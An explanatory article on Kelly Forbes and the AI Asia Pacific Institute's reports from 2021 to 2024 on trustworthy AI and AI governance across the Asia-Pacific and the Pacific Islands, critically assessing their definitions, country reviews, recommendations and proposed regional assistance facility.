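# Kelly Forbes and the AI Asia Pacific Institute's reports on trustworthy and responsible AI

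## The institute and its first reports on trustworthy AI, to 2022

The AI Asia Pacific Institute (AIAPI) is a nonprofit organisation that studies how countries in Asia and the Pacific govern artificial intelligence. Kelly Forbes, a lawyer, is its president and executive director. Since 2021 AIAPI has published reports on the region's laws, voluntary guidelines and national strategies for AI. The 2021 and 2022 reports are about "trustworthy AI", an idea that AIAPI took from European policy work and applied to a region where few governments had passed laws on AI.

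Forbes trained in both common law, in which courts follow earlier judgments, and civil law, which rests on written codes. Development Asia, a website of the Asian Development Bank, lists both qualifications, along with past leadership roles in the International Law Association, a society for the study of international law. According to *Kelly Forbes*, a profile by the speakers' agency Champions Speakers, Forbes took a law degree at UNICURITIBA in Brazil and a diploma in legal practice at the Australian National University. The profile says Forbes became secretary and president of the association's chapter in the Australian state of Victoria in 2013 and a founding member of its Singapore branch in 2015. It dates the AIAPI post, a guest lectureship at Bond University in Australia and a seat on the review board of the journal *AI and Ethics* to 2020. AI Speakers Agency's *Kelly Forbes* lists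 the same posts in nearly the same words, so it is hardly separate confirmation. The AI Summit Singapore's *Kelly Forbes*, a profile for a conference in May 2026, still gives both AIAPI titles.

AIAPI was active by 2020. Its podcast had reached episode 28 before a second season opened in January 2021, and several of those episodes dealt with the COVID-19 pandemic. It has also held webinars and written policy briefs. Its stated purpose has changed over the years. In 2021 AIAPI described itself as connecting the region for dialogue on AI, and in 2023 as addressing the social, legal and ethical risks of AI through international cooperation. By October 2025 the emphasis had moved to growth, with Singapore Technology Week's *Kelly Forbes* describing Forbes's work at AIAPI as strengthening economies through the responsible development and adoption of AI.

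### What "trustworthy" means

The AI Asia Pacific Institute (AIAPI) defines trustworthy AI as AI that is "lawful, ethically adherent, and technically robust". This wording comes from an endnote in its 2023 report, which refers readers to its first report, from 2021, for more. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an AIAPI web page from the time of the first report, explains that lawful AI complies with laws and regulations, ethical AI adheres to ethical principles, and robust AI is safe, secure and reliable.

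The same three parts appear in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a European Commission expert group published in April 2019. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) credits the group with formalising the concept. AIAPI's page gives no source, but its explanations of "lawful" and "ethical" match the European ones almost word for word. The European group wanted systems to be both technically and socially robust, since a system that works as designed can still do unintended harm, but AIAPI's short definition covers only technical robustness.

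The second, more important difference is in existing law. The European group set out four ethical principles and seven practical requirements, and said that its guidelines did not deal with the lawful part. It could leave that part out because the European Union already had a strict data protection law and a body of equality and consumer law. Much of the Asia-Pacific had less law of this kind. Vietnam's decree on personal data took effect only in 2023, and Brunei was still drafting its law that year. Where few laws apply, calling a system lawful tells the public little about it, so trust has to depend more on the other two parts.

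Clearview AI's search engine for faces satisfied one part of the definition and failed another. The American company built it from photographs copied from social media and other websites. The software was reliable, and its algorithm ranked among the most accurate in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in late 2021. But in November 2021 Australia's information commissioner found that Clearview had breached Australians' privacy by collecting their pictures without permission.

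Failures of the other kinds are common too. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a guide for people who build such systems, lists vulnerability to imperceptible attacks, bias against underrepresented groups and weak protection of privacy. Vulnerability to attack is a lack of robustness. Bias and weak privacy protection are ethical failures that may also be illegal, depending on the country, so the same product can pass the legal test in one country and fail it in another.

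### The OECD and UNESCO texts

Two intergovernmental texts are more detailed than the three-part definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles have two halves.

Five principles apply to everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI. Their systems should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge the results, and be robust, secure and safe. The people and organisations behind a system should be accountable for how it works. Five recommendations are for governments, which should invest in research, support the data and infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their policies, prepare workers for change and cooperate across borders.

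None of this is legally binding, but it has been influential. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) recommends the OECD's principles and policy database to policymakers over the many other frameworks it lists.

Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea are the only Asia-Pacific members of the OECD. Nearly every state in the region belongs to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including data, gender, culture, the environment, education and health. It is mainly for governments, which both use AI and write the rules for it, but also for companies, researchers and anyone else involved during the life of an AI system. In places it is more specific than the OECD's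 text. It rejects the use of AI for social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and mass surveillance, and calls on governments to introduce ethical impact assessments for AI systems.

AIAPI published its first report in July 2021, four months before UNESCO's members adopted the UNESCO Recommendation. The report could draw on the European guidelines and the OECD Principles, but at most on a draft of the Recommendation. The Asia-Pacific region took part in developing both the OECD and UNESCO texts. South Korea helped negotiate the OECD Principles and hosted the Asia-Pacific consultation on the UNESCO text in 2020.

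### Soft law and hard law

Both texts are soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and voluntary codes that no court or regulator enforces. Hard law means statutes and regulations backed by penalties or other means of enforcement. Australia had both in 2021. Its AI Ethics Framework of 2019, which the government aligned with the European guidelines, sets out eight voluntary principles for companies. Its Privacy Act of 1988 has no special provisions on AI, but the commissioner used it against Clearview. A country without an AI statute may therefore still have hard law that applies to AI.

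Most governments in the region preferred soft law. Japan's economy ministry concluded in July 2021, the same month as AIAPI's first report, that binding rules for AI across all sectors were unnecessary for the time being. The ministry worried that such rules would hold back innovation and fail to control the risks. Soft law is also quicker to write and easier to change, which is useful when the technology changes so fast.

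The weakness of soft law is that nobody has to comply, and often nobody checks. Hilary Sutcliffe, who runs a British nonprofit on trust and technology, told AIAPI's listeners in early 2021 that public trust would not follow unless people saw soft law "actually working". There was little evidence to show them. The *Executive Summary* of a review of the OECD's policy database covers the 62 nations that had reported their AI initiatives by August 2022, and concludes that governments had yet to evaluate them effectively. A government could therefore publish principles and report them to the OECD without ever learning whether any company had changed its behaviour.

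### The reports of 2021 and 2022

*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) compared AI policies in the region before AIAPI did, with chapters on India, China and Australia alongside others on Europe and the United States. AIAPI covered only the Asia-Pacific and returned to it every year. Its three reports from 2021 to 2023 are all titled *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Asia-Pacific Region*.

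For the first report, AIAPI ran a survey with the stated aim of identifying the current state of trustworthy AI in the region, and invited visitors to its website to take part. An open invitation tends to attract people who already follow AI ethics, so the answers are a poor guide to what the region's public or companies think and do. The 2021 report's lasting contribution to the series is its three-part definition, which the 2023 report uses. The 2023 report repeats none of the survey's figures.

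The 2022 report, published in July, was narrower in scope but more detailed. According to the AI Asia Pacific Institute's podcast notes, it concentrates on Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India, and assesses each country's best practices, opportunities and challenges, and prospects for collaboration. The purpose was to describe each country's approach to trustworthy AI and look for common ground on which the five could work together.

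The AI Asia Pacific Institute (AIAPI) accompanied the report with a podcast season. The season opened in July and August with two discussions of the findings, one on Singapore, South Korea and Japan and the other on Australia and India. It then featured interviews with Arunima Sarkar on India and Wan Sie Lee on Singapore. On 17 October, AIAPI added a conversation about South Korea with Seongwook Heo, a law professor at Seoul National University and former judge.

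AIAPI also argued for international cooperation in the season's trailer, *Season 4* (2022). It described AI as "transnational and borderless" and said the technology was developing at unprecedented scale and speed. It added that calls for trustworthy AI were growing louder and that countries needed to cooperate to achieve it. Since governments were also under increasing pressure to regulate, AIAPI wanted them to find common ground and coordinate.

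There is a practical case for this, especially for smaller countries. Australia's industry department argued in 2023 that Australia, as a relatively small, open economy, needs rules in harmony with those abroad to benefit from AI systems supplied worldwide. But AI's borderless nature is at least as good a reason for global rules as for regional ones, and the trailer gives no reason to set rules for the Asia-Pacific in particular.

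In May 2021, two months before AIAPI's first report, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and its partners held an online meeting on AI ethics in the region. Wright and Egan (2021), in *10 takeaways from our meetup on AI Ethics in the APAC Region*, record that one group questioned whether a single policy for the region was desirable, or even possible, given its many cultures and very different levels of trust in government. From the other group, they give the example of Singapore, where the government had put face-recognition cameras in many public spaces and met little protest. They conclude that no single solution would fit.

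AIAPI's method partly answers this objection, because it starts with each country's own approach and only then looks for overlap. But the choice of countries made overlap easier to find. Three of the five (Singapore, South Korea and Australia) ranked in the top ten of a 2022 index of governments' readiness to use AI in public services. Agreement among them is weak evidence about Cambodia, which ranked 132nd of 181. AIAPI did not bring more of Southeast Asia into the series until 2023.

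Similar lists of principles can also hide differences. *Never trust, always verify*, a 2022 review of the principles that governments and organisations attach to trustworthy AI, found that human rights, privacy, fairness, transparency, safety and security, among others, appeared on every continent it compared. Some other principles did not, such as sustainability, which was missing in Asia, Oceania and Africa. Emphasis also differed, with documents from Europe and North America stressing the avoidance of harm and those from Asia, Oceania and South America stressing well-being. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found that countries with the same principles in their documents define each of them slightly differently, and warned that this could have large effects on international norms and on whether national rules can work together. Two governments might both promise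 fairness and still reject each other's audits, so the convergence AIAPI wanted would have to include definitions and tests.

According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Asia still had no common initiative comparable to the African Union's AI strategy.

### Who wrote the reports

The reports appear under AIAPI's name, so it is hard to tell how much of any of them is Forbes's own work. In the acknowledgements of the 2023 report, AIAPI credits two research interns, Joseph Negrine and Ruby Liptak, with the research and preparation. It also thanks Wendy Bonython, an associate professor of law at Bond University, for helping to edit the report, and its advisory board for their insights. The acknowledgements do not name Forbes. The report's endnotes cite the 2022 report under AIAPI's name, with no individual author.

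Forbes has led AIAPI throughout the series and so shares responsibility for what it chose to publish. Tech Policy Press' *Peter Brimble* describes Brimble, AIAPI's board chair and vice president, as the person who guides its strategic direction. Forbes's personal work is a smaller body of material that includes the second season of the podcast, which Forbes hosted in 2021, public talks, and articles under Forbes's name, for which Tech Policy Press' *Kelly Forbes* is a contributor page. The definition of trustworthy AI and the case for regional cooperation are AIAPI's positions. Forbes has promoted them as its head, but the 2023 acknowledgements and endnotes don't identify Forbes as their author.

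## The 2023 brief on ChatGPT and the review of thirteen countries

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after AIAPI's second report, and the chatbot had 100 million users within two months. In May 2023 AIAPI turned to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). That month it published a policy brief, *ChatGPT and Other Generative AI Systems*, and three podcast episodes on how governments should regulate the technology. Later that year, in its third annual report, AIAPI reviewed the AI policies of thirteen countries and made four recommendations to governments.

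### The brief and the interviews

In its annual report, the AI Asia Pacific Institute cites the brief on four risks of generative AI: disinformation, loss of privacy, infringement of copyright and other intellectual property rights, and bias. A language model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it copied from the web, and that text contains personal details, copyrighted work and prejudice. The model can write false statements as fluently as true ones, so people can easily use it to produce disinformation.

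AIAPI described the brief as an outline of critical risks and potential concerns. It hoped the interviews would produce "tangible recommendations for regulators and policymakers", according to its podcast notes. AIAPI released the first episode of *Examining Regulation for ChatGPT* (2023), with Toby Walsh and Stuart Russell, on 16 May 2023. Episodes with Pedro Domingos and Luciano Floridi followed on 23 and 31 May. The brief was already out when the Domingos episode appeared, so it was not a summary of the finished series.

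All four guests were prominent academics. Walsh is a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, and Russell, of the University of California at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Both campaign against autonomous weapons. Domingos is a professor emeritus at the University of Washington who wrote *The Master Algorithm*, a book on machine learning. Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford and Bologna, works on the ethics of information. Only Walsh worked in the Asia-Pacific, and none of the four was a regulator. They were well placed to explain what generative AI might do, but less well placed to advise a ministry in Jakarta or Phnom Penh on which rules it could enforce.

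The interviews had little visible influence on AIAPI's later advice. The annual report quotes none of the four interviewees. Russell had signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models, and told the World Economic Forum that the pause was needed so that "regulation can catch up". AIAPI does not discuss a pause in the report. To help regulation keep up, it recommends flexible rules that governments revise as the technology changes.

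### How AIAPI compared the countries

The thirteen countries are Australia, Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. AIAPI wanted to include more of Southeast Asia and to give a more concise overview than in earlier years. AIAPI left out India, one of the five countries in the 2022 report, without giving a reason.

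The review doesn't describe its method. Its 114 endnotes suggest a desk review, since they cite government documents, law firms' newsletters, news stories and think-tank papers. AIAPI quotes officials and experts from remarks they had made elsewhere, such as in a ministry's press release or a trade magazine. Each country gets about a page. In 2022 AIAPI had assessed every country on the same three points, but in 2023 it used no common checklist, so the countries are hard to compare. The section on Brunei is largely about training schemes and digital plans, while the one on Vietnam gives the number of posts that Facebook and TikTok removed at the government's request.

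The citations also need checking. The endnote for Thailand's draft decree on AI businesses leads to a 1962 royal decree on tax exemptions. Several other notes refer to earlier notes by the wrong number, which suggests that someone reordered the text late in editing.

The review is organized around a spectrum from soft law to hard law. AIAPI places most of the region near the soft end and finds few governments willing to pass binding rules. It takes its labels for the two ends from Hiroki Habuka of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, who contrasted "holistic and hard-law based" regulation with "sector-specific and soft-law based" regulation.

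Those labels combine whether the rules are binding with whether one set of rules covers every use of AI. China's rules are binding, but each covers a particular kind of technology. Japan now has a general AI law with no penalties. Neither country fits at either end of a single scale from soft to hard, so the scale leaves out part of what a government has to decide.

### China, Japan, Singapore and Cambodia

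China had the most binding rules of the thirteen, with three sets of national rules taking effect within eighteen months. The first, from March 2022, covers the algorithms that recommend content online. They must not lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and companies must protect older users from fraud. The second, from January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", or highly realistic artificial content, and bans its use for disinformation. The third, from 15 August 2023, covers generative AI. Providers must respect intellectual property when they choose training data, reduce the risk of bias, and keep their systems in line with the state's core values. AIAPI notes that the final text, unlike the earlier draft, exempts research institutions and systems built for use overseas, because it applies only to services open to the public in China.

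Japan took the opposite course on general regulation but already had binding rules for particular industries. For example, high-speed algorithmic trading firms must have risk management systems, and large online platforms must meet transparency and fairness standards. Japan was unusually permissive on copyright. Its law lets developers train AI on protected works without permission, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or emotions in the work and the use doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright holder. AIAPI cites its brief for several risks, including copyright infringement, which depends heavily on national law.

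Singapore relied on voluntary guidance and went furthest in turning it into tests. Its Model AI Governance Framework covers how companies should handle ethical questions when they use AI. AI Verify, a software toolkit, lets companies test their systems against agreed principles and produce a report. Singapore's central bank also published five papers in 2022 on how financial firms can assess the fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency of their AI.

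AIAPI gets two of Singapore's dates wrong. It dates the Model Framework to 2018, but the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) announced it in Davos on 23 January 2019, according to IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019). The error may come from an earlier paper, since OpenGov Asia reports that the framework built on guidelines from June 2018. AIAPI also says IMDA released AI Verify on 7 June 2023, but IMDA announced the toolkit on 25 May 2022 as a basic version for companies to try, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot*. On 7 June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, Singapore launched the AI Verify Foundation, which brings outside developers into the work on the toolkit.

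The first error is minor, but the second matters more because AI Verify is AIAPI's main example of good practice. By the time of the report, the toolkit had been available to companies for a year and had attracted more than 50 of them, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). AIAPI could have asked these companies what they had found and whether they had changed any products as a result. Instead, it presents AI Verify as a new release and gives no results.

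Cambodia had no rules specific to AI. Its industry and science ministry had published its first report on AI in May 2023, in which it called for agreement on guiding principles and named privacy, accountability and human values as concerns for any future law. The government was then planning university courses, open-source communities and better infrastructure. Cambodian officials therefore needed very different things from AIAPI's recommendations than officials in China or Japan did.

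### The four recommendations

AIAPI gives all thirteen governments the same advice, in less than two pages.

It asks them first to work with universities, industry and civil society, either by funding research on AI ethics and governance or by setting up forums for these groups. This should make rules fairer, win public support and reveal risks that officials would miss. The example given is AI Verify, but it is only a partial one because the members that Microsoft lists for the foundation, such as Adobe, Meta and Singapore Airlines, are all companies. A forum of companies can improve a testing tool, but people who are refused a job or a loan by an AI system need another way to take part.

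The second recommendation is to maintain public trust. Governments should consult the public on proposed rules, explain the rules' purpose, keep them proportionate to specific risks, monitor compliance and assign responsibility. AIAPI's model is Australia, which in June 2023 asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. Thailand, also covered in the report, is a harder case. AIAPI cites a critic, Hongladarom, who found that Thailand had not genuinely involved the public in its policy or told people how the spread of AI would affect them. AIAPI says it is unclear whether the drafting of the Thai decree fixed this, and the recommendation does not discuss this case.

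AIAPI then urges governments to join international forums and watch what other countries do, so that they can borrow ideas and notice important differences. The only forum it names here is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of governments that share research on AI policy. Only five of the thirteen countries belonged to it: Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea. Eight of the thirteen are members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which would have been an easier place for them to start.

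Finally, governments should keep revising their regulations. AIAPI suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules and a regulator's supervision. It also suggests rules based on broad principles such as fairness and transparency, and self-regulation by industry. All three keep the law flexible, but a sandbox needs existing rules to relax and staff who understand the product, and a country at Cambodia's stage may have few of either. Self-regulation needs less from the state, but it fits poorly with the advice to monitor compliance. AIAPI doesn't say whether a regulator, an auditor or the companies themselves would check that companies follow the rules they write.

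### Accountability, from the OECD to AIAPI

AIAPI refers to other frameworks mostly when it describes countries. It compares Thailand's draft decree with the European Union's AI Act, and Vietnam's data decree with Europe's data protection law. It mentions the OECD AI Principles because South Korea helped negotiate them. In its own recommendations, it cites only a web page about AI Verify and the Australian discussion paper.

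Under the OECD's 2019 accountability principle, everyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system should be accountable for its proper functioning and for respecting the other principles, according to their role and the context. Australia's voluntary principle from the same year is more specific, in that the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and accountable for the system's outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee it. Under a separate Australian principle, people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge it. AIAPI lists accountability among Australia's principles, and its second recommendation calls for "a clear system for monitoring compliance" and for imposing responsibility where there are risks.

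The OECD and Australian principles describe how the people behind a system should behave, and AIAPI usefully adds that governments should check that they do. This recommendation addresses the main weakness of soft law, and it applies as much to voluntary codes as to statutes.

But the recommendation leaves out most of the detail. Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, and the software wrongly rejects people from one district. Under Australia's principles, the supplier should be able to name who chose the training data, the bank should be able to name who approved the software, and the applicants should have a way to contest the result. A government following AIAPI's sentence would know that it needed a monitoring system, but not whether to monitor the supplier or the bank, or what to offer the applicants. AIAPI could have kept these points without adding much length. In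 February 2023, the Boston Global Forum's *Concept notes for Regulation Framework for ChatGPT and AI Assistants* (2023) included clear lines of responsibility and a right to seek redress in one sentence.

The report names UNESCO only in an endnote, in the title of a South Korean press release about the 2020 consultation. Yet the UNESCO Recommendation was nearly two years old when the report came out, and all thirteen countries belong to UNESCO, while nine of them are outside the OECD. The Recommendation includes ethical impact assessments, which examine a system's likely effects on people before anyone uses it. The governments AIAPI was advising had already agreed to these assessments, and AIAPI missed an opportunity by not suggesting them as a way to monitor compliance.

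### The countries in 2026

Three years of lawmaking have put AIAPI's country findings to the test, and they hold up unevenly.

AIAPI's reading of Japan was the most accurate. It described a government that wanted economic growth from AI and saw no need for general binding rules. Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025, but Zac Amos, writing for TechNode Global, calls it non-binding. The act sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and a national plan, states principles such as transparency and safety, and leaves industry to apply them.

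AIAPI reported that a South Korean parliamentary committee had passed an AI act in February 2023, and wrote that this would be the country's first comprehensive AI law. It was right to expect such a law, but that bill lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. A newly elected Assembly passed a different act in December 2024, which took effect on 22 January 2026. AIAPI had stressed self-regulation and voluntary ethics committees, and had grouped South Korea with Japan as a country that largely left private bodies to make and enforce the rules. The new act promotes the industry, but it also requires companies to label generative AI output and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those in health care and hiring. Fines are at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

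Vietnam has gone further than AIAPI's account suggested it would. In 2023 AIAPI found a new decree on personal data and a draft technical standard that took a risk-based approach but lacked a rigorous way to assess risk. In December 2025 Vietnam's legislature passed a general law on AI that sets stricter duties for riskier systems. The law took effect in March 2026.

In Australia, by contrast, the government issued a voluntary safety standard in 2024 and proposed guardrails for high-risk AI, but changed course in 2025 and published guidance on six practices instead, according to Amos. AIAPI's 2023 description of Australia as relying on general laws supplemented by voluntary guidance therefore still fits. The consultation that AIAPI presented as a model gave the public a say, but it has not led to an AI law.

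The claim that few governments in the region wanted hard law was fair in 2023, though South Korea and Vietnam have since joined China in adopting it. AIAPI's explanation of who would regulate first has held up less well. It reasoned that governments usually promote AI before they regulate it, so developed countries might regulate before developing ones. South Korea fits this pattern, but Vietnam now has a binding general law on AI while Japan and Australia, both much richer, do not. Political choice seems to have mattered more than the stage of development. AIAPI allowed for this elsewhere in the report by listing a country's regulatory philosophy among the factors that decide its approach.

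### General advice for very different countries

Officials would have to work out most of the detail of the four recommendations themselves. AIAPI sets no deadlines or priorities and does not say which agency should do the work or what it might cost. A government could claim to have followed two of them by sending a delegate to a conference and holding a short consultation.

AIAPI could have given more specific advice from the evidence it had. It reports that Indonesia's own AI strategy recommended a data ethics board in 2020 and that the government had not created one, so AIAPI could have urged the government to do so. Other reviews have also found more concrete common ground. Dominic Paulger's *Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024) compares Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and finds shared measures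 such as tracing and labelling AI-generated content. Regulators can write rules about labelling, and the public can see whether companies obey them.

There is still a good case for AIAPI's general approach. Paulger's five countries all had experienced regulators, while AIAPI was also writing for Brunei and Cambodia. A detailed rule that suited Singapore might have been useless or harmful in a country with little AI to regulate. The South China Morning Post's *AI regulation looms should Asia follow West's lead and risk killing innovation* reports that Amit Joshi, a professor at the business school IMD, thought in 2023 that waiting and watching was the most practical course for the time being. It also warns that badly designed laws could hold back AI in remote parts of Asia where public services are poor. Advice about process (consult people, check compliance, study other countries, revise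 the rules) is useful at any stage and lasts longer than advice about particular technologies. A detailed blueprint from August 2023 would have become outdated in South Korea, which had to start again with a new bill, and in Australia, which reversed its plans within about a year.

This justifies general principles, but not identical instructions for every country. AIAPI could have kept its four headings and suggested a first step under each for countries at different stages. Under the second heading, for example, Cambodia might begin by choosing a ministry to receive complaints about AI, while Australia, which already had a privacy regulator with powers to investigate, might publish the results of its checks. This would have added perhaps a page. The report is more useful as an introduction to the region's policies in mid-2023 than as a plan for any one government.

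## The 2024 report on the Pacific Islands and the advice to ASEAN

AIAPI's fourth annual report, *The State of Artificial Intelligence in the Pacific Islands*, covers sixteen countries and territories, from Papua New Guinea, with more than ten million people, to Niue, with fewer than two thousand. The 2022 report had covered five countries and the 2023 report thirteen, none of them small Pacific island states. On 16 August 2024, AIAPI released *Season 6* (2024), the trailer for a podcast season on the fourth report's findings.

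Forbes is a named author of the report this time, along with Brimble, Singh and Ian Yihwan Cho, according to *The State of Artificial Intelligence in the Pacific Islands* (Singh, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Simran Singh is a research associate at AIAPI, so the summary is AIAPI's own account of its work.

The Pacific Islands are far from large markets, exposed to natural disasters and climate change, and short of workers, and they want to preserve their cultural heritage. The earlier reports had hardly touched on these problems. AIAPI thought AI could help with all of them, for example by improving disaster forecasts and health care delivery. In Japan and Singapore, it had described how governments were managing a technology already in wide use. Many island governments still lacked the connections, staff and data to use AI at all, so AIAPI had to start from a more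 basic question.

The report also covers Australia and New Zealand because of their role in the islands' economic aid, security, politics and environmental programmes, according to the Pacific Islands News Association (PINA). Together with the sixteen, they make up the full membership of the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body. AIAPI also used them as a benchmark, and their AI strategies as examples the islands could borrow from.

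### Findings across the sixteen islands

None of the sixteen had an active AI strategy. Governments had begun projects ranging from digital payments to medical records software, but Singh explains that most of their effort went into general digital services. Few had data protection laws, and the public knew little about what AI could do or about its risks.

AIAPI compared countries using the Government AI Readiness Index, which scores governments on their AI strategy, technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The Fiji Times' *Fiji ranked 96 in AI Readiness Index* quotes the results. Fiji came 96th of 193 countries. Nauru scored highest of the islands, 13.44 points behind New Zealand. The other island countries with a score all ranked outside the top 100. Seven islands had no score because there was too little data. AIAPI blamed the low ranks partly on small, scattered populations and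 distance from major markets.

Nauru's lead is a reason to treat these ranks with caution. *What the Pacific can teach us about effective regional AI policymaking* (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, reports that 4G networks cover less than half the population in each of Nauru, Tuvalu and the Solomon Islands. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), drawing on discussions with people in the region, put Fiji, Tonga and Samoa ahead in digital readiness, followed by Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands.

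AIAPI was right to stress how much the islands differ. Tonga now has commercial 5G and is designing AI tools to help people deal with the government in their own language, according to the United Nations Development Programme article *The Pacific's Stake in Shaping AI's Future*. Connections have also improved since the report. By September 2026, every member of the Forum had a link to an undersea cable for the first time (Ligaiula, 2026). But cables are fragile. A volcanic eruption in 2022 badly disrupted Tonga's connections, and the satellite service Starlink played a vital part in restoring them.

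Later research supports the finding on data protection. In April 2025 UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, launched a study of internet-related laws in the region. None of the fifteen countries studied had a comprehensive data protection law, according to The Fiji Times' *Report reveals gaps in Fiji's cyber laws*, although Vanuatu and Timor-Leste had drafts. Laws on cybercrime and electronic transactions were more developed. However, France has extended the European Union's data protection law to its Pacific territories, according to The Strategist's *Australia and the EU should work with the South Pacific on AI* (2025). These include New Caledonia and French Polynesia, two of the sixteen places in AIAPI's report.

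The report's three case studies provide little information about AI that islanders built or chose. In Fiji, the British company Tractable and the UN Capital Development Fund introduced a smartphone app for reporting property damage after a disaster. The International Monetary Fund developed a way to track the islands' trade using satellite data. The third case is a six-month trial of Microsoft's generative AI in the Australian public service, which has far more staff and money than any island government. The cases show that outside organisations could supply useful tools, but they are weak evidence that island governments could select, check or maintain them.

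### Fiji

Fiji was among the best-prepared of the sixteen. AIAPI reported that 85.2 per cent of its people were online, a figure quoted in The Fiji Times' *85.2 per cent of population online*. The government was running a four-year programme to put public services online, and in December 2023 the cabinet approved work on a National Digital Strategy. In March 2024 the deputy prime minister announced plans for a framework to protect internet users from AI threats.

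Fiji had no specific law on personal data, according to the passages of the report in The Fiji Times' *Plans to protect AI users*. Its 2013 constitution protects privacy, including the confidentiality of personal information, and separate laws on banking, tax, medicine, legal practice and cybercrime deal with unauthorised disclosure. Doctors and banks therefore had to keep clients' details private, but a company that collected photographs or messages to train an AI system might not have had a comparable duty.

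In a chapter on Fiji's science and research in *Leading the Pacific Islands*, Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid (2026) write that Fiji "has a Data Protection Act", which contradicts both the 2024 report and the UNCTAD study. They give no date or source for the act, so this is probably a mistake unless Fiji passed one after the study.

The chapter is more useful on skills and funding. The University of the South Pacific teaches machine learning and data science, but its courses are limited and it has few postgraduate places. Students go to Australia and New Zealand on scholarships, and many graduates work abroad. Fiji has no high-performance computing centre and no national budget line for AI research.

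Foreign partners have filled some of these gaps. KPMG promised 40 jobs at a centre in Suva, and the Chinese city of Guangzhou gave a secondary school an AI laboratory, according to East Asia Forum's *Pacific island nations must reboot regional AI leadership*. Forbes and colleagues also describe the Tractable app, which estimates damage to homes from residents' photographs so that insurers can settle claims in days instead of months. The claim about speed is a promise from Tractable's own 2022 announcement, not a result measured after a cyclone.

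### The Technical Assistance Facility

A country of ten or twenty thousand people can hardly employ its own specialists in AI law, security and procurement. AIAPI proposed that the islands share them through a Pacific Islands AI Technical Assistance Facility. In the 2024 report, the Facility's main job is to help each government write and carry out an AI strategy. It would provide expertise, run training programmes and help allocate resources as new problems arise.

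Devpolicy Blog's *Bridging the divide* (2025), an article by the policy researcher David Hua and Brimble, describes four tasks:

- **Strategies:** help governments develop and implement national and regional plans for AI.
- **Laws:** help them modernise their rules and make them compatible, so that a supplier could offer the same system in Samoa and Tonga without starting again.
- **Joint projects:** bring countries together on uses of AI that benefit several of them.
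- **Skills:** train specialists and teach the public to use AI productively.

Neither Singh's summary nor the Devpolicy article names a funder, host or budget for the Facility. Hua and Brimble think the Pacific Islands Forum and a regular meeting of the region's technology ministers are well placed to help countries share what they learn about AI, so either might oversee the Facility. They also mention that Australia and the Asian Development Bank (ADB) already support work on responsible AI in the region, so these two are the obvious funders to approach.

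Donors have built something similar for roads, ports and other infrastructure. The Pacific Region Infrastructure Facility (PRIF) coordinates projects and gives technical assistance. Its *Regional Interventions to Strengthen Digital Readiness and Resilience in Pacific Island Countries* lists its partners as the ADB, the World Bank, the European Union, the European Investment Bank, and agencies of Australia, Japan, New Zealand and the United States. An AI facility on this model could raise money quickly, but its partners would all be outside donors and lenders. That would fit poorly with AIAPI's fifth recommendation, that Pacific Islanders have agency over AI. Seats for island governments on the Facility's board would help, and AIAPI could have proposed them.

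It is also unclear how much the help would cover. Suppose a foreign company offers the health ministry of Kiribati a tool that reads X-rays. The ministry would need someone to test the tool on local patients, read the contract and check for errors a year later. The four tasks cover the strategy and law behind such a purchase, and perhaps training for officials, but not clearly the testing. Forbes and colleagues report that academics and civil society groups in Fiji worry about this lack of local capacity to audit AI systems. Standards Australia began a project in June 2026 to write guidance for six Pacific governments, including tools for responsible procurement, but the governments will still need people to check the systems they buy.

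Amanda Watson, who has written about mobile networks in Papua New Guinea, raised a different objection in a comment on the Devpolicy article. Watson asked whether the islands need separate AI strategies when they could include AI in the digital strategies they already have or are writing. AIAPI agreed in principle but replied that AI changes so fast that a separate strategy might be easier to update. It also called its Facility a "potential mechanism" for regional cooperation, which suggests the idea was still at an early stage a year after the report.

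Watson's approach seems better for most of the sixteen, because the same few officials would probably have to write, consult on and carry out both strategies. Fiji has included AI in its National Digital Strategy for 2025 to 2030. A short annex on AI could be revised as often as AIAPI wants. Larger countries may have reason to go further. Papua New Guinea plans a national register of AI systems and an AI act, according to Digital Watch's *Papua New Guinea plans AI framework centred on data sovereignty and legislation*.

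### Which frameworks the islands should borrow

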